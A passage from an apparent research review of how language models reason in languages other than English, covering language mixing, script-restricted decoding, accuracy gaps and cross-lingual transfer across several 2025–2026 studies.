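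The latent reasoning scores for AIME are close to zero in every language. The models solved few of these problems from partial traces, so there were few early answers to find. The largest of the three averaged only 18% accuracy in English. Experiments with other models also suggest that early answers become rarer as problems get harder. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often identify the answer near the start of the trace. On graduate-level science questions, their accuracy started near chance and improved as the trace went on.

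In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested how much the written steps affect the answer. They altered one step in a correct trace and made the model continue from there. When they changed numbers in traces for grade-school problems, Gemma-2-9B gave a wrong answer 4% of the time, compared with 65% for multi-step arithmetic from a harder test. Difficulty mattered less for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model that Liu and colleagues also used, because that model was less affected by errors overall.

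These experiments used English tests, but how much a model relies on its trace can also depend on the trace's language. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed a number in the last sentence of MGSM traces. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model's accuracy fell by 16 percentage points in English, 57 in German and 60 in French. The model gave the altered number as its answer 12% of the time in English, 43% in German and 46% in French.

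Yet the latent reasoning scores for these languages are almost the same, at 0.53, 0.51 and 0.51. The model seems to have the answer early about equally often in English and French, but in French it is much more likely to switch to a number in the text. Similar scores and rank curves would not show this difference. English traces don't always matter less, though. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the same change led to a 74-point drop in English, and in a 70-billion-parameter model, it affected Chinese the least.

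If a model relies more on its written reasoning when problems are hard, results from easy problems can't establish that it solves hard ones the same way in every language. In that case, the choice of language should also matter most on hard problems, where models often change languages.

### When do models mix languages?

Wang and colleagues studied traces in which a model switches languages without being told to. Their main test was a set of logic puzzles in which the model must work out which characters are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. The puzzles had two to eight characters and came in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi and Japanese. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions from 18 subjects in up to 15 languages.

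They identified the language of each line and measured mixing by the entropy of the languages across lines, which is zero when every line is in the same language. This measure misses complete switches, since a Hindi question with an entirely English trace also has an entropy of zero. Mixing was rare when the question was in English or Chinese and common otherwise. It mostly increased with the number of characters and the level of the subject, for example from elementary to college mathematics, and was more common in science and mathematics than in the humanities. The final answers usually stayed in the language of the question.

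Training on another model's traces seems to increase mixing. The average entropy was 0.07 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.23 for the version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* instead links mixing to RL with rewards for correct answers. After such training, QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages in 77% of its responses to Chinese mathematics problems, compared with 15% for the base model. Sometimes it switched to a single English word, such as "undefined", which takes one token while the Chinese equivalents take two. It also switched for technical terms and stock phrases like "Final Answer". Sometimes it changed language completely after getting stuck, but often still failed.

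This last pattern makes it hard to tell from ordinary traces whether mixing languages helps. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) reports that, across more than 80,000 traces, frequent switching correlated with wrong answers, while mostly English reasoning and accurate switches correlated with right ones. Hard problems could cause both the switching and the errors.

### Does the mix match the hidden states?

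Wang and colleagues also used the logit lens to find the most likely token at each layer and recorded its script. For Hindi puzzles in the 70-billion-parameter model, Latin script dominated most layers, and Devanagari, the script of Hindi, appeared only in the last ones. As the puzzles got harder, the share of Latin script rose in both the layers and the trace. Across difficulty levels, the correlation between the two shares ranged from 0.72 to 0.996 for Arabic and Hindi in three models.

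These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each one is calculated from only seven points, one per difficulty level, and any two quantities that rise steadily with difficulty will correlate strongly. Some agreement is also unavoidable. When the model is about to write an English word, the states in its last layers must favour that word, so more English in the trace means more Latin script in those layers.

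Latin script in the middle layers also doesn't necessarily mean that the model is reasoning in English. The logit lens tends to overstate English, and *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* found the same tendency on open-ended prompts. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses both the logit lens and patching to offer another explanation. When a model had to write Norwegian Nynorsk, English function words such as "the" reached 47% of the probability at layer 22 and fell to 3% by layer 33. The paper interprets this as a default towards English and other common languages in Latin script, which later layers override.

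### What happens when a model may not use a script?

The most informative part of the study is an intervention. Wang and colleagues used restricted decoding to control the script of the trace, then let the model answer freely. The table shows average accuracy on the puzzles for models with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, all trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1:

| Language of the puzzle | No restriction | Own script only | Latin script only | Chinese characters only |
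|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% |
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% |

In Hindi, restricting the reasoning trace to Latin script raised accuracy from 32% to 46% in the smallest model, 39% to 60% in the middle one and 33% to 71% in the largest. Without the restriction, the models therefore did not default to the script that gave the best accuracy. In the largest model, about a quarter of the unrestricted Hindi traces never reached an answer, so some of its gain may have come from finishing more often. This can't explain much of the middle model's gain, because that model already reached an answer 99% of the time.

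When the models could use only Devanagari, they solved 3% to 6% of the Hindi puzzles. Labelling every character at random would solve about 7% on average, so the models did no better than guessing, perhaps because they had had little practice writing long arguments in Hindi. The result is no evidence about whether they would use a different method in Hindi if they could write it well. The weakness may also be specific to the smaller models, since the full DeepSeek-R1, without restrictions, solved at least 88% of the Hindi puzzles at every level.

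A single widely used script doesn't always give the best results. On Arabic puzzles, the middle model reached 81% when it could use both Arabic and Chinese characters, compared with 49% in Latin script alone and 35% without restrictions. A simple preference for English or Chinese doesn't easily explain this.

### How each view accounts for mixing

If a model solved the whole problem internally and then only wrote out the solution, the language it wrote in should have little effect on whether the solution was right. Blocking a script changed accuracy a lot, so the written language must affect the process that leads to the answer. Because the written language affects this process, and training mostly leaves the language of the trace free, a switch may indicate that the next step is easier for the model in the new language. We can't tell from the switch alone whether the step is easier to solve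 or easier to write.

On the surface view, the difficulty is in writing out the reasoning. The middle layers could compute the same next step in Hindi as in English even if the model then words it wrongly, and harder puzzles need longer traces, which leave more room for such mistakes. The collapse in Devanagari fits this explanation well. It would be evidence against this view if the gap remained in a model that wrote Hindi as fluently as English.

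All three models did worse on Chinese puzzles in Latin script than in Chinese characters, including one built on Llama, a family of models trained mostly on English. On the English-centred view, a model drifts into English because it then doesn't have to convert its English-like internal states into another language. That view can account for the Chinese results only if there is also a second centre for Chinese, or if switching languages hurts performance more than using English helps.

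On the dependence view, switching to English gives a model access to methods it rarely uses in Hindi, such as working through cases one at a time. The accuracy gains from Latin script are compatible with this, but accuracy alone can't show that the methods changed.

Swapping traces between languages helps separate the effect of the trace from the effect of the question. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter model Chinese grade-school questions with its own Telugu traces, accuracy was 40%. With Telugu questions and Chinese traces, it was 87%. Much of the difference therefore comes from what the model wrote rather than how well it understood the question. They also translated Telugu and Swahili traces into English before giving them back to the model, which usually raised accuracy further. If the translations kept the original steps, the model used the same reasoning better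 in English, which the surface view can explain as a failure to read Telugu and Swahili well. However, the machine translation may also have repaired some of the mistakes.

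## How much accuracy is lost by reasoning in another language, and why?

Reasoning in a language other than English usually lowers a model's accuracy, but estimates of the loss range from almost nothing to nearly 30 percentage points. The largest losses occur in models with little or no training in reasoning in the other language. When Lasbordes and colleagues trained models on similar amounts of English and non-English reasoning traces, the average loss was only 1.9 to 3.5 points, although it was larger on competition mathematics.

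A loss that small is sensitive to details of the experiment, such as translation quality, the limit on trace length, and whether the model states its answer in the requested form.

### Models with little practice

Qi and colleagues measured how accuracy changes when a prefix forces a model to reason in a given language. For the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy averaged over 11 languages fell from 26% to 17% on AIME and from 40% to 33% on graduate-level science questions, but rose slightly on grade-school mathematics, from 70% to 72%. Skywork-OR1, a stronger model of the same size, fell from 45% to 30% on AIME. These figures may understate the accuracy lost by switching from English, because the averages include English and the models already used the requested language in a third to a half of their AIME traces without the prefix.

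When Qi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 reasoning traces translated into Japanese, Thai or Telugu, it reasoned in those languages much more reliably, but its accuracy fell on every test. Training on 250 traces recovered only a little of the lost accuracy.

Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, found larger losses. They tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in nine languages, including French, Chinese, Telugu and Swahili. For the 32-billion-parameter model, reasoning in the language of the question instead of English lowered accuracy on AIME by 28.8 points on average. In all nine languages, this model scored no higher than a 7-billion-parameter version that read and reasoned in English.

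They changed the language of the question and the language of the trace one at a time, to separate the effect of reading in another language from the effect of reasoning in it. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B-Base after SFT on 20,000 English traces. The last two rows are averages over the nine languages. MATH-500 is a set of math problems, mostly easier than those in AIME.

| Question | Trace | MATH-500 | AIME |
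|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 94.6% | 42.3% |
| Other language | English | 90.4% | 40.1% |
| Other language | Same as question | 62.0% | 15.9% |

Changing the language of the question cost 2 to 4 points. Changing the language of the trace as well cost another 24 to 28.

But this model was trained on long reasoning only in English, so the last row mostly shows how well that training carries over to other languages. When Barua and colleagues instead trained the same base model on 1,000 traces translated into Telugu, it scored 15% on AIME in Telugu, compared with 3% after the English training, which used twenty times as many examples. In French, where the English training had carried over fairly well, switching to French traces made little difference (31% and 29%).

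They also compared Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version with extra pre-training on over a trillion tokens of mathematical text in English and Chinese. After identical SFT on English traces, the math version did slightly better than the ordinary version on MATH-500 questions in other languages when it reasoned in English. When it reasoned in the language of the question, its average was 13%, compared with 32% for the ordinary version. Even in Chinese, accuracy fell from 76% to 40%. The math version could evidently still do the mathematics, so the extra pre-training probably made it worse at writing long traces in those languages.

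### Equal training in both languages

For each language, Lasbordes and colleagues trained a native specialist and an English-pivoted one. The two had matched training and differ mainly in the language of their reasoning traces. The table shows the English-pivoted specialist's score minus the native one's, in points, so a negative number means native reasoning did better.

| Language | Average | Grade-school mathematics | General knowledge | Graduate-level science | AIME | Coding |
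|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| German | 3.1 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| Spanish | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 5.2 | −0.6 |
| Chinese | 3.1 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 5.2 | −0.4 |
| Swahili | 3.5 | −3.5 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 12.0 | 1.8 |

AIME accounts for about half of the average gap in French, German and Spanish, and two-thirds of it in Swahili. On the other tests the differences are mostly between 1 and 4 points.

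On Swahili questions, reasoning in Swahili instead of English lowered accuracy by 12 points on AIME but raised it by 3.5 points on grade-school mathematics. One possible reason is that a model reasoning in English has to translate the question first. Translation mistakes may be the main source of error on easy problems, while on hard ones the long argument that follows matters more.

Barua and colleagues also tested the same base model on AIME, so their results can be compared with those of the matched experiment. Their model scored 29% on French questions after training on 1,000 translated French traces, and 46% on the same questions after training on 20,000 English traces. The gap was 17 points, compared with 7 in the matched experiment, where the specialists also scored much higher, at 56% and 63%. Part of the 17-point gap therefore came from giving English far more training than French.

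### Does reinforcement learning recover the loss?

DeepSeek reported a slight drop in performance when it rewarded R1 for keeping its traces in one language. Gurgurov and colleagues, who also used a language reward, reported a better result. The first version of *ReasonXL* gives these averages over six tests for SmolLM3-3B, which reasoned only in English before training and only in the target language afterwards:

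| Language | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 63.5% | 53.6% | 65.4% |
| Italian | 64.9% | 65.9% | 71.0% |
| Spanish | 66.0% | 61.7% | 66.1% |
| French | 64.5% | 58.3% | 65.7% |

All four languages end up level with the original model or ahead of it, and Gurgurov and colleagues write that RL "largely recovers performance". The share of the SFT loss that RL recovered is

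(accuracy after RL − accuracy after SFT) / (accuracy before training − accuracy after SFT).

Averaged over all six tests, RL recovered 102% of the loss in Spanish and 119% in French. But only three of the tests cover mathematics and science, while the others cover general knowledge, reading comprehension and regional knowledge. On the mathematics and science tests, RL recovered 98% of the loss in French and 56% in Spanish, so "largely" is accurate for French but overstates the Spanish result. On the harder of the two mathematics tests, the Spanish model got slightly worse during RL.

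The general-knowledge scores suggest that some of the accuracy lost in SFT was not due to weaker reasoning. The German model's score fell from 66.5% to 47.1% after SFT, then rose to 69.6% after RL. The RL stage used only mathematics problems, so it can't have taught the model the history or biology it seemed to have forgotten. More likely, the model still had the knowledge after SFT but often failed to finish its answer or to give it in the requested format. The RL reward included points for correct formatting and a penalty for repetition, which would have corrected both problems.

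Gurgurov and colleagues didn't give the same RL to a copy that reasoned in English, and such a copy might have improved even more. They also tested the final models with an added instruction to reason before answering, which they didn't give the original model. These results show that a model can reason in German or Italian without ending up worse than it started, but they don't measure how much accuracy it loses by not reasoning in English.

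### A 17-point loss that disappeared

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained four open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. The models have 21 to 36 billion parameters but use only about 4 billion per token. In an early test, a fine-tuned model scored 17.5 points lower in Greek than in English. The English test had an easier mix of questions, so this gap isn't good evidence that the model reasoned much better in English.

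They then used the same questions in both conditions, required answers in the same language and changed only the language of the trace. The difference was 1.4 points, or 0.65 standard errors, so the standard error must be about 2.2 points and the 95% interval extends about 4 points either side of the estimate. That rules out a loss close to 17.5 points, but the experiment could easily miss a loss of 2 or 3 points, like the one in the matched experiment.

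They also trained one model three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and some of the starting weights. The three copies scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any single change they made to the data or training method. The weakest copy failed to put its answer on the requested line in 41% of cases, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so formatting errors probably explain part of its low score.

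Formatting errors also explain much of the apparent loss of accuracy in the Qwen-based model that Kirouane and Petrocheilos released. On Greek mathematics problems it scored 83.3%, compared with 92.9% for the original model, whose traces mixed Greek with English. Among responses that gave the answer on the requested line, the gap nearly vanished, with scores of 95.8% and 96.0%. This comparison isn't perfect, since each model may have been more likely to follow the format on problems that were easier for it.

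Differences between training runs seem unlikely to explain the gaps of 1.9 to 3.5 points that Lasbordes and colleagues found. All five gaps are in the same direction and lie within 1.6 points of one another. If training noise were several points, five separately trained pairs should have given more scattered results. Lasbordes and colleagues tested each specialist many times, which averages out the randomness in its answers but not in its training, so noise could still account for some of the differences between languages, such as the smaller gap in Spanish.

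### Japanese reasoning on Japanese questions

Jinnai's Japanese-reasoning model did about as well as English-reasoning models on most tests with English questions. It did worse on mathematics and graduate-level science questions in Japanese, even though it never had to change language there. Jinnai suspects this is because most of the training problems were in English, while the reasoning traces were in Japanese.

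The measured accuracy loss may be too small because of the test's token limit. Every model had a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, and the Japanese model had learned to stay within it because longer responses lost reward during training. On one biology question, its trace was 1,646 characters long, while Qwen-3-8B's English trace was 11,963. Japanese needs fewer characters than English for the same content, but that is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. If the limit cut off more English traces than Japanese ones, the English-reasoning models would have done better without it, and the measured loss from reasoning in Japanese would have been larger.

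Jinnai also tested whether reasoning in Japanese helps with questions about Japanese culture. The model scored 86.7% on moral judgements about everyday situations in Japan, while Swallow, the Japanese-trained model it was built from, scored 88.3%. On Jubaku, a test of cultural bias, the model scored 85.8% and Swallow 97.9%. The model also did worse than Swallow on moral scenarios written by English speakers and translated into Japanese. Jinnai therefore attributes the lower scores to a general loss of social judgement after training on mostly mathematics and code, so the tests are weak evidence about the effect of the reasoning language.

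The study leaves it unclear how easily such a model goes back to English. Jinnai mentions reversion and concludes that languages distant from English need persistent pressure during training, but doesn't report how often it happened. Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw no sign of reversion in Greek. After a round of RL that rewarded correct answers but not the language of the trace, their model still reasoned in Greek on 98% of Greek questions.

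### Understanding the question

In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the gap comes from models failing to understand the question. They observe that a model's trace often shows recognisable signs of misunderstanding. The gap narrowed when they used translation only where they detected such failures.

This finding and that of Barua and colleagues mostly concern different gaps, although they seem to contradict each other. Barua and colleagues found that the language of the question lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points and the language of the trace by 24 to 28. Misunderstanding the question can explain why a model does worse on a Swahili question than on the same question in English, but it explains less well why accuracy falls when the question stays in Swahili and only the trace changes from English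 to Swahili.

Lasbordes and colleagues tested the effect of the question's language by giving each native specialist the English versions of the tests. The specialists still reasoned in the language they were trained in. The English specialist scored 77.0% on the same questions.

| Reasoning language | Questions in the same language | English questions | Gain from English questions | Remaining distance from the English specialist |
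|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.4% | 73.7% | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| German | 72.6% | 73.9% | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| French | 72.4% | 73.8% | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Chinese | 70.8% | 74.5% | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Swahili | 67.0% | 72.4% | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Every non-English specialist did better on English questions, although none had been fine-tuned on English. Lasbordes and colleagues call understanding the question "a primary bottleneck". That fits Chinese and Swahili, where it accounts for more than half of the accuracy gap with the English specialist, but in the three European languages it accounts for less than a third.

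Each of the last two columns reflects more than one cause. Most of the tests were originally written in English, and the versions in other languages may contain translation errors, so a model can fail a question without misunderstanding the language. The remaining distance includes the effect of the training text, since only the English specialist learned from original questions and traces. Still, that distance is 2.5 to 4.6 points, similar to the gaps of 1.9 to 3.5 points between native and English-pivoted specialists. Both comparisons suggest that a few points of the loss come from the trace and the training behind it, not from reading the question.

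### Translated traces and token budgets

Lasbordes and colleagues treat their gap of 1.9 to 3.5 points as an upper bound because translation errors mostly affect the native specialists. That is reasonable for this model and these tests, but the gap could be larger on harder problems, as it is on AIME in their own results.

Barua and colleagues found that training on translations of DeepSeek-R1's English traces usually worked better than training on traces R1 wrote directly in the target language. They produced the direct traces by having R1 solve 1,000 problems in each language. Translations did better by an average of 24 points in Chinese, 9 in French, and between 1 and 4 in most other languages. The direct traces did better only in Marathi. This could mean that R1 reasons less well in the target languages than in English, or that the traces it writes in them are harder to learn from. It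 doesn't show that translated reasoning is better than good reasoning originally written in French, because nobody had a large collection of such reasoning to compare.

Lasbordes and colleagues trained specialists on budgets from about 100 million to 10 billion tokens, and accuracy rose with the budget in every language. Swahili trailed French, German, Spanish and Chinese by 18 points at the smallest budget and by 7 at the largest. Those four languages stayed 4.5 to 6 points behind English at every budget, so more translated text alone may not close the gap with English, at least within that range. Each specialist answered questions in its own language, so part of this gap comes from reading the question rather than from reasoning.

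Token limits also affect accuracy when a model answers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that Greek needs 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English, so the same limit allows fewer than half as many words. Even a model that reasons equally well in both languages will therefore reach the limit more often in Greek.

Barua and colleagues looked for other causes by sorting the mistakes that a 70-billion-parameter distilled model made on AIME. When the model reasoned in English about questions in other languages, faulty reasoning steps accounted for 48% of its errors, and failures to produce proper output, such as endless repetition, for less than 1%. When it reasoned in the language of the question, the figures were 34% and 11%. The share due to mistakes in applying mathematical concepts rose slightly, from 21% to 25%. Because the total number of errors differs between the two conditions,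 the fall from 48% to 34% doesn't mean the model made fewer faulty steps. But the rise in failed output shows that some of the loss comes from difficulty in writing the language at length.

### What accuracy leaves open

After all these corrections, there is probably still a small cost to reasoning in a language other than English, and it is larger on hard mathematics. The surface view can explain this without any change in how the model solves problems. Suppose that at each step, a French trace has an extra chance ε of a fatal slip in wording, and that the model is otherwise equally good in both languages. Over n steps,

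accuracy in French / accuracy in English = (1 − ε)ⁿ.

In the matched experiment, this ratio was 0.982 on grade-school mathematics and 0.887 on AIME. The same ε produces both ratios if AIME traces have about 6.5 times as many steps, since ln 0.887 is about 6.5 times ln 0.982. That seems plausible for competition problems. But the same calculation gives 1.4 times as many steps in Chinese and 19 times as many in German, and it fails in Swahili, where native reasoning did better on the easier test. Slips in wording may therefore explain some of the loss, but probably not all of it.

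The English-centred view also predicts a gap, because the model has to convert English-like states into French at every step. The dependence view can explain why the gap varies between tests, since an English trace might lead the model to check its work more often, which would help most on AIME. The layer swap described earlier closed most of the average gap in French while the traces stayed in French, so most of that gap isn't an unavoidable result of writing French. But the swap's success is compatible with either explanation, better training data in English or English-like middle layers.

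Equal average accuracy is also hard to interpret, because gains on some tests can offset losses on others. The Spanish model in the first version of *ReasonXL* averaged 66.1%, almost exactly the same as the original English-reasoning model. But it scored more than 4 points lower on both the harder mathematics test and graduate-level science, and about 3 to 4 points higher on reading comprehension and regional knowledge.

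Two models can also get the same score on a single test by solving different problems. If each solves 60 out of 100, they may solve the same 60 or have as few as 20 in common. Comparing which problems the native and English-pivoted specialists solve would therefore be more informative than comparing their averages, with two French specialists from separate training runs as a baseline. If the French and English-pivoted specialists disagreed no more often than the two French ones, the reasoning language would have little effect on which problems the model can solve. If they disagreed much more often, the language would matter even where the averages were equal.

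## Does training to reason in one language carry over to tasks in others?

If a model learns to reason in German and then does better on Chinese questions, what it learned was probably not tied to German. Gurgurov and colleagues used a version of this argument when they called the shift in their models' reasoning language "largely superficial".

Reasoning learned in English carries over well to questions in other widely used languages. The evidence about reasoning learned in German or French is weaker, mainly because it is unclear which language the models reasoned in when researchers tested them in other languages.

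### What transfer can show

The argument from transfer makes several unstated assumptions. The training must have taught the model something about reasoning, not just how to finish a trace or format an answer. The test must be hard enough for a change in reasoning to affect the score. Researchers also need to know which language the model reasons in during the test. If the model reads a Chinese question and reasons about it in German, a good score shows that it understands Chinese, but not that its reasoning in Chinese has improved.

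If training a model to reason in German also improves its reasoning in Chinese, the two languages probably share whatever the training improved. Unchanged Chinese scores are weaker evidence of sharing, because a model that keeps its German reasoning in separate weights could learn to reason in German without affecting its Chinese.

### Four models tested in eight languages

In the first version of their paper, Gurgurov and colleagues tested their four SmolLM3-3B models, each trained to reason in one language, on questions in eight languages. The table shows the change from the original model in percentage points, averaged over grade-school mathematics (MGSM) and a reading comprehension test. The last column leaves out the language the model was trained to reason in.

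| Trained to reason in | English | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | German | Italian | Spanish | French | Mean of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | −2.3 | +4.1 | +2.0 | −0.7 | +2.0 | +0.8 | +2.0 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Italian | −1.0 | +3.4 | +2.3 | +1.8 | +0.1 | +5.1 | +2.6 | +4.0 | +1.9 |
| Spanish | −3.5 | +1.6 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −3.3 | −0.1 | +2.2 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| French | −3.9 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
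| *Original score* | 91.6 | 74.1 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 83.6 | 83.3 | 82.9 | 82.9 | |

They also gave the models six English tests of general knowledge and common sense. The original model averaged 81.4%. The Italian, French and German models scored 0.6, 0.7 and 1.2 points lower, and the Spanish model scored 3.2 points lower. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that the model kept its original knowledge and that its comprehension of other languages is "broadly preserved".

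That is a fair description of the scores, but most of the changes in the table are small and go in both directions. This is stronger evidence that the training did little damage than that the languages share a way of reasoning.

### Which language did the models reason in?

Gurgurov and colleagues don't report the language of the traces in these tests. They gave each trained model an instruction in the language of its training before every question, so the German model may well have reasoned in German throughout.

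Results from other models are mixed. The specialists that Lasbordes and colleagues trained on a similar amount of text kept reasoning in French or Swahili when the questions were in English, without being told to. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, used RL to reward nine small models for reasoning in the language of the question, with questions in a single language. (GRPO is a common RL method.) On questions in languages the models hadn't trained on, 51% of the traces were in the training language, 35% in the language of the question and 9% in English. But in *Beyond English-Centric Training* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a 3-billion-parameter model still answered 94% of English questions in English after SFT on German solutions.

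If Gurgurov and colleagues' models did keep to their training language, each column of the table compares two reasoning languages on the same questions. For a Chinese question, the original model reasoned in English, while the German-trained model would have reasoned in German. Similar scores would mean that German can replace English as the reasoning language even for questions in a third language. This fits the surface view, but is not evidence about reasoning written in Chinese.

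This reading would also explain the losses in English. On English questions, the original model could reason in the language of the question while the trained models had to switch, and scores fell in all four cases. On questions in a model's own training language, the original model had to switch and the trained one didn't, and scores rose in all four cases. The general-knowledge tests were also in English, so the same explanation could account for the losses there. Checking the language of the traces would settle whether this explanation is right. If the models reasoned in English on English questions and still did worse, the training would have damaged something beyond the choice of words.

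### How much do the changes mean?

Many of the changes are too small to interpret individually. MGSM has 250 problems per language, so five more correct answers on it raise the average of the two tests by one point. The original model's score is also uncertain: for these two tests in Italian, it is about 79% in one part of the paper and 83% in the table above. Every trained model is compared with the same original score, so if that score is too high in one language, all four models will seem to have got worse there. The four losses in English are therefore not independent. Still, they average 2.7 points, and the general-knowledge scores also fell, so some of the loss is probably real.

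The results also differ between models more than the languages would suggest. Italian is closely related to Spanish and French, yet the Italian model improved in six of the other seven languages, while the Spanish and French models got worse in six. Chance differences between training runs could explain this. But in the October version of the paper, which used a larger corpus, the Spanish and French models again did worse than the original model in their own languages, while the German and Italian models did not. The Spanish and French data or training settings may have worked less well.

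The gains may have a cause unrelated to German or Italian. MGSM consists of problems translated from GSM8K, an English collection that also supplied some of the RL problems. Any model rewarded for correct, properly formatted answers to this kind of problem is likely to improve at it. Dobler and colleagues' results suggest how large such an effect can be. They trained SmolLM3-3B with RL on generated puzzles in one language at a time and rewarded it for reasoning in English. Its accuracy on easy mathematics rose by 19.8 points in the language of the puzzles and by 19.1 points in other languages. The model was not learning a new reasoning language, so something else in the training must have caused the gain.

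Easy tests can also miss serious losses. In the same study by Dobler and colleagues, after training in a single language, Qwen3-4B's accuracy in other languages rose by an average of half a point on easy mathematics but fell by an average of 20.7 points on hard mathematics. Training on English questions mostly prevented the drop. SmolLM3-3B held up better on hard problems when it reasoned in English, but its accuracy on them fell sharply after training to reason in Chinese. Dobler and colleagues ran each training setup only once and note that better settings might have avoided some of the losses. Still, the losses show that good scores on MGSM and a reading test don't establish that a model's reasoning is intact.

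"Largely superficial" is therefore a reasonable guess about the training's effect on these models, but the table would look much the same if the training had changed how they reason on hard problems.

### Learning to reason only in English

The clearest cases of transfer start from English. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to reason at length on only 1,000 English examples, mostly in science and mathematics. On MGSM, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 92.8% in English, up from 82.0% for the model it was built from. The average across the ten other languages rose almost as much, from 69.8% to 79.8%, and the Swahili score rose 15 points.

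These models still reasoned mostly in English. Yong and colleagues describe a pattern they call "quote-and-think", in which the model quotes a phrase from the question in its original language and discusses it in English. Given a Japanese problem about the fibre needed for a robe, the model quoted the phrase for "half that amount" of white fibre, worked out in English that "that" referred to the blue fibre, and did the sum. The original model had usually answered in the language of the question. So the gain outside English combines the effects of reasoning for longer and of switching to English, the model's best language.

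The English specialist trained by Lasbordes and colleagues shows where this kind of transfer stops. It reasoned in English about questions in every language:

| Language of the questions | English specialist | English-pivoted specialist for that language |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.4% | 74.3% |
| French | 74.3% | 75.0% |
| German | 73.5% | 75.7% |
| Chinese | 66.5% | 73.9% |
| Swahili | 38.0% | 70.5% |

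Both kinds of specialist wrote their traces in English, but only one was trained on questions and answers in the language of the test. That training made almost no difference in French and Spanish, so English training had already supplied nearly everything the model needed. In Swahili, it added more than 32 points. Since both kinds reasoned in English, the English specialist must have had trouble reading the questions or writing the answers in Swahili.

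Transfer in the other direction worked far better. The Swahili specialist did better on English questions than on Swahili ones, although it reasoned in Swahili and had seen no English during fine-tuning. It should have struggled with the English questions too if reasoning skill were tied to the language in which a model learned it. A simpler explanation is that the base model already understood English from pre-training but had seen little Swahili. Transfer would then depend mostly on how well the model knows the language of the test.

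Long training in one or two languages may also make a model worse at understanding others. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples in English and Chinese scored 22% on MGSM in Swahili, compared with 56% for the model trained on 1,000 examples. Yong and colleagues attribute the lower score to forgetting. The two models had slightly different starting points, so the comparison is not exact.

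None of these tests required the models to reason in a new language. The experiment by Barua and colleagues described earlier did. The skill learned from English traces carried over to French traces but hardly at all to Telugu ones, perhaps because the model couldn't write Telugu well enough to use it. Researchers could run a similar test on the German-trained SmolLM3-3B, using a prefix to make the original and trained models reason in Chinese, to see whether the German training had helped.

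### When training in German produces English reasoning

In RL, the training traces can be in an unexpected language. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base on mathematics problems in English, German or Chinese, and found that training on German or Chinese problems gave better results across languages than training on English ones. This looks like evidence against the English-centred view.

On a translated version of MATH-500, the model trained on German problems averaged 61.4% across six languages, and the model trained on English problems averaged 55.7%. But the German-trained model never reasoned in German. For example, its trace for a German question about a cake sale was in English except for "Kekse", a word kept from the question. The English-trained model answered 96% of German questions in German.

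| RL training | Average over six languages | German questions answered in German |
|---|---|---|
| English problems | 55.7% | 96% |
| German problems | 61.4% | 0% |
| German problems, with an instruction to use German | 60.5% | 0% |
| German problems, with the instruction and a language reward | 52.0% | 99.9% |

Training on German problems seems to have taught the model to switch to English, which a model trained on English problems had no need to learn. The German-trained model led by 10 points on German questions, but the two models scored 62.8% and 62.7% on English questions, where switching couldn't help. Switching may not fully explain the German-trained model's advantage, because on the easier MGSM it also led on English questions, by 91.0% to 85.8%.

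*Cross-lingual Collapse* treats the same tendency as a failure, and uses its title phrase for traces that drift during RL towards the dominant language of a model's pre-training. Whether the drift is a benefit or a failure depends on whether one wants accuracy or readable traces. For the argument from transfer, the drift means that the language of the training problems does not reliably show what the model learned. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures in Huang and colleagues' study could conclude that reasoning learned in German carries over to Chinese, when the model had learned to reason in other languages, mostly English.

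The drop to 52.0% with a language reward may be due to the reward's design rather than to German reasoning being much worse. Huang and colleagues rewarded staying in German as heavily as answering correctly. Dobler and colleagues rewarded the language only when the answer was correct, at half the weight, and found much smaller losses on average.

Dobler and colleagues also made it possible to study the language of the problems separately, because in their main comparison the models reasoned mostly in English whatever the training language. This is how much accuracy rose, in percentage points and averaged over nine models, on new examples of the kinds of puzzle used in training:

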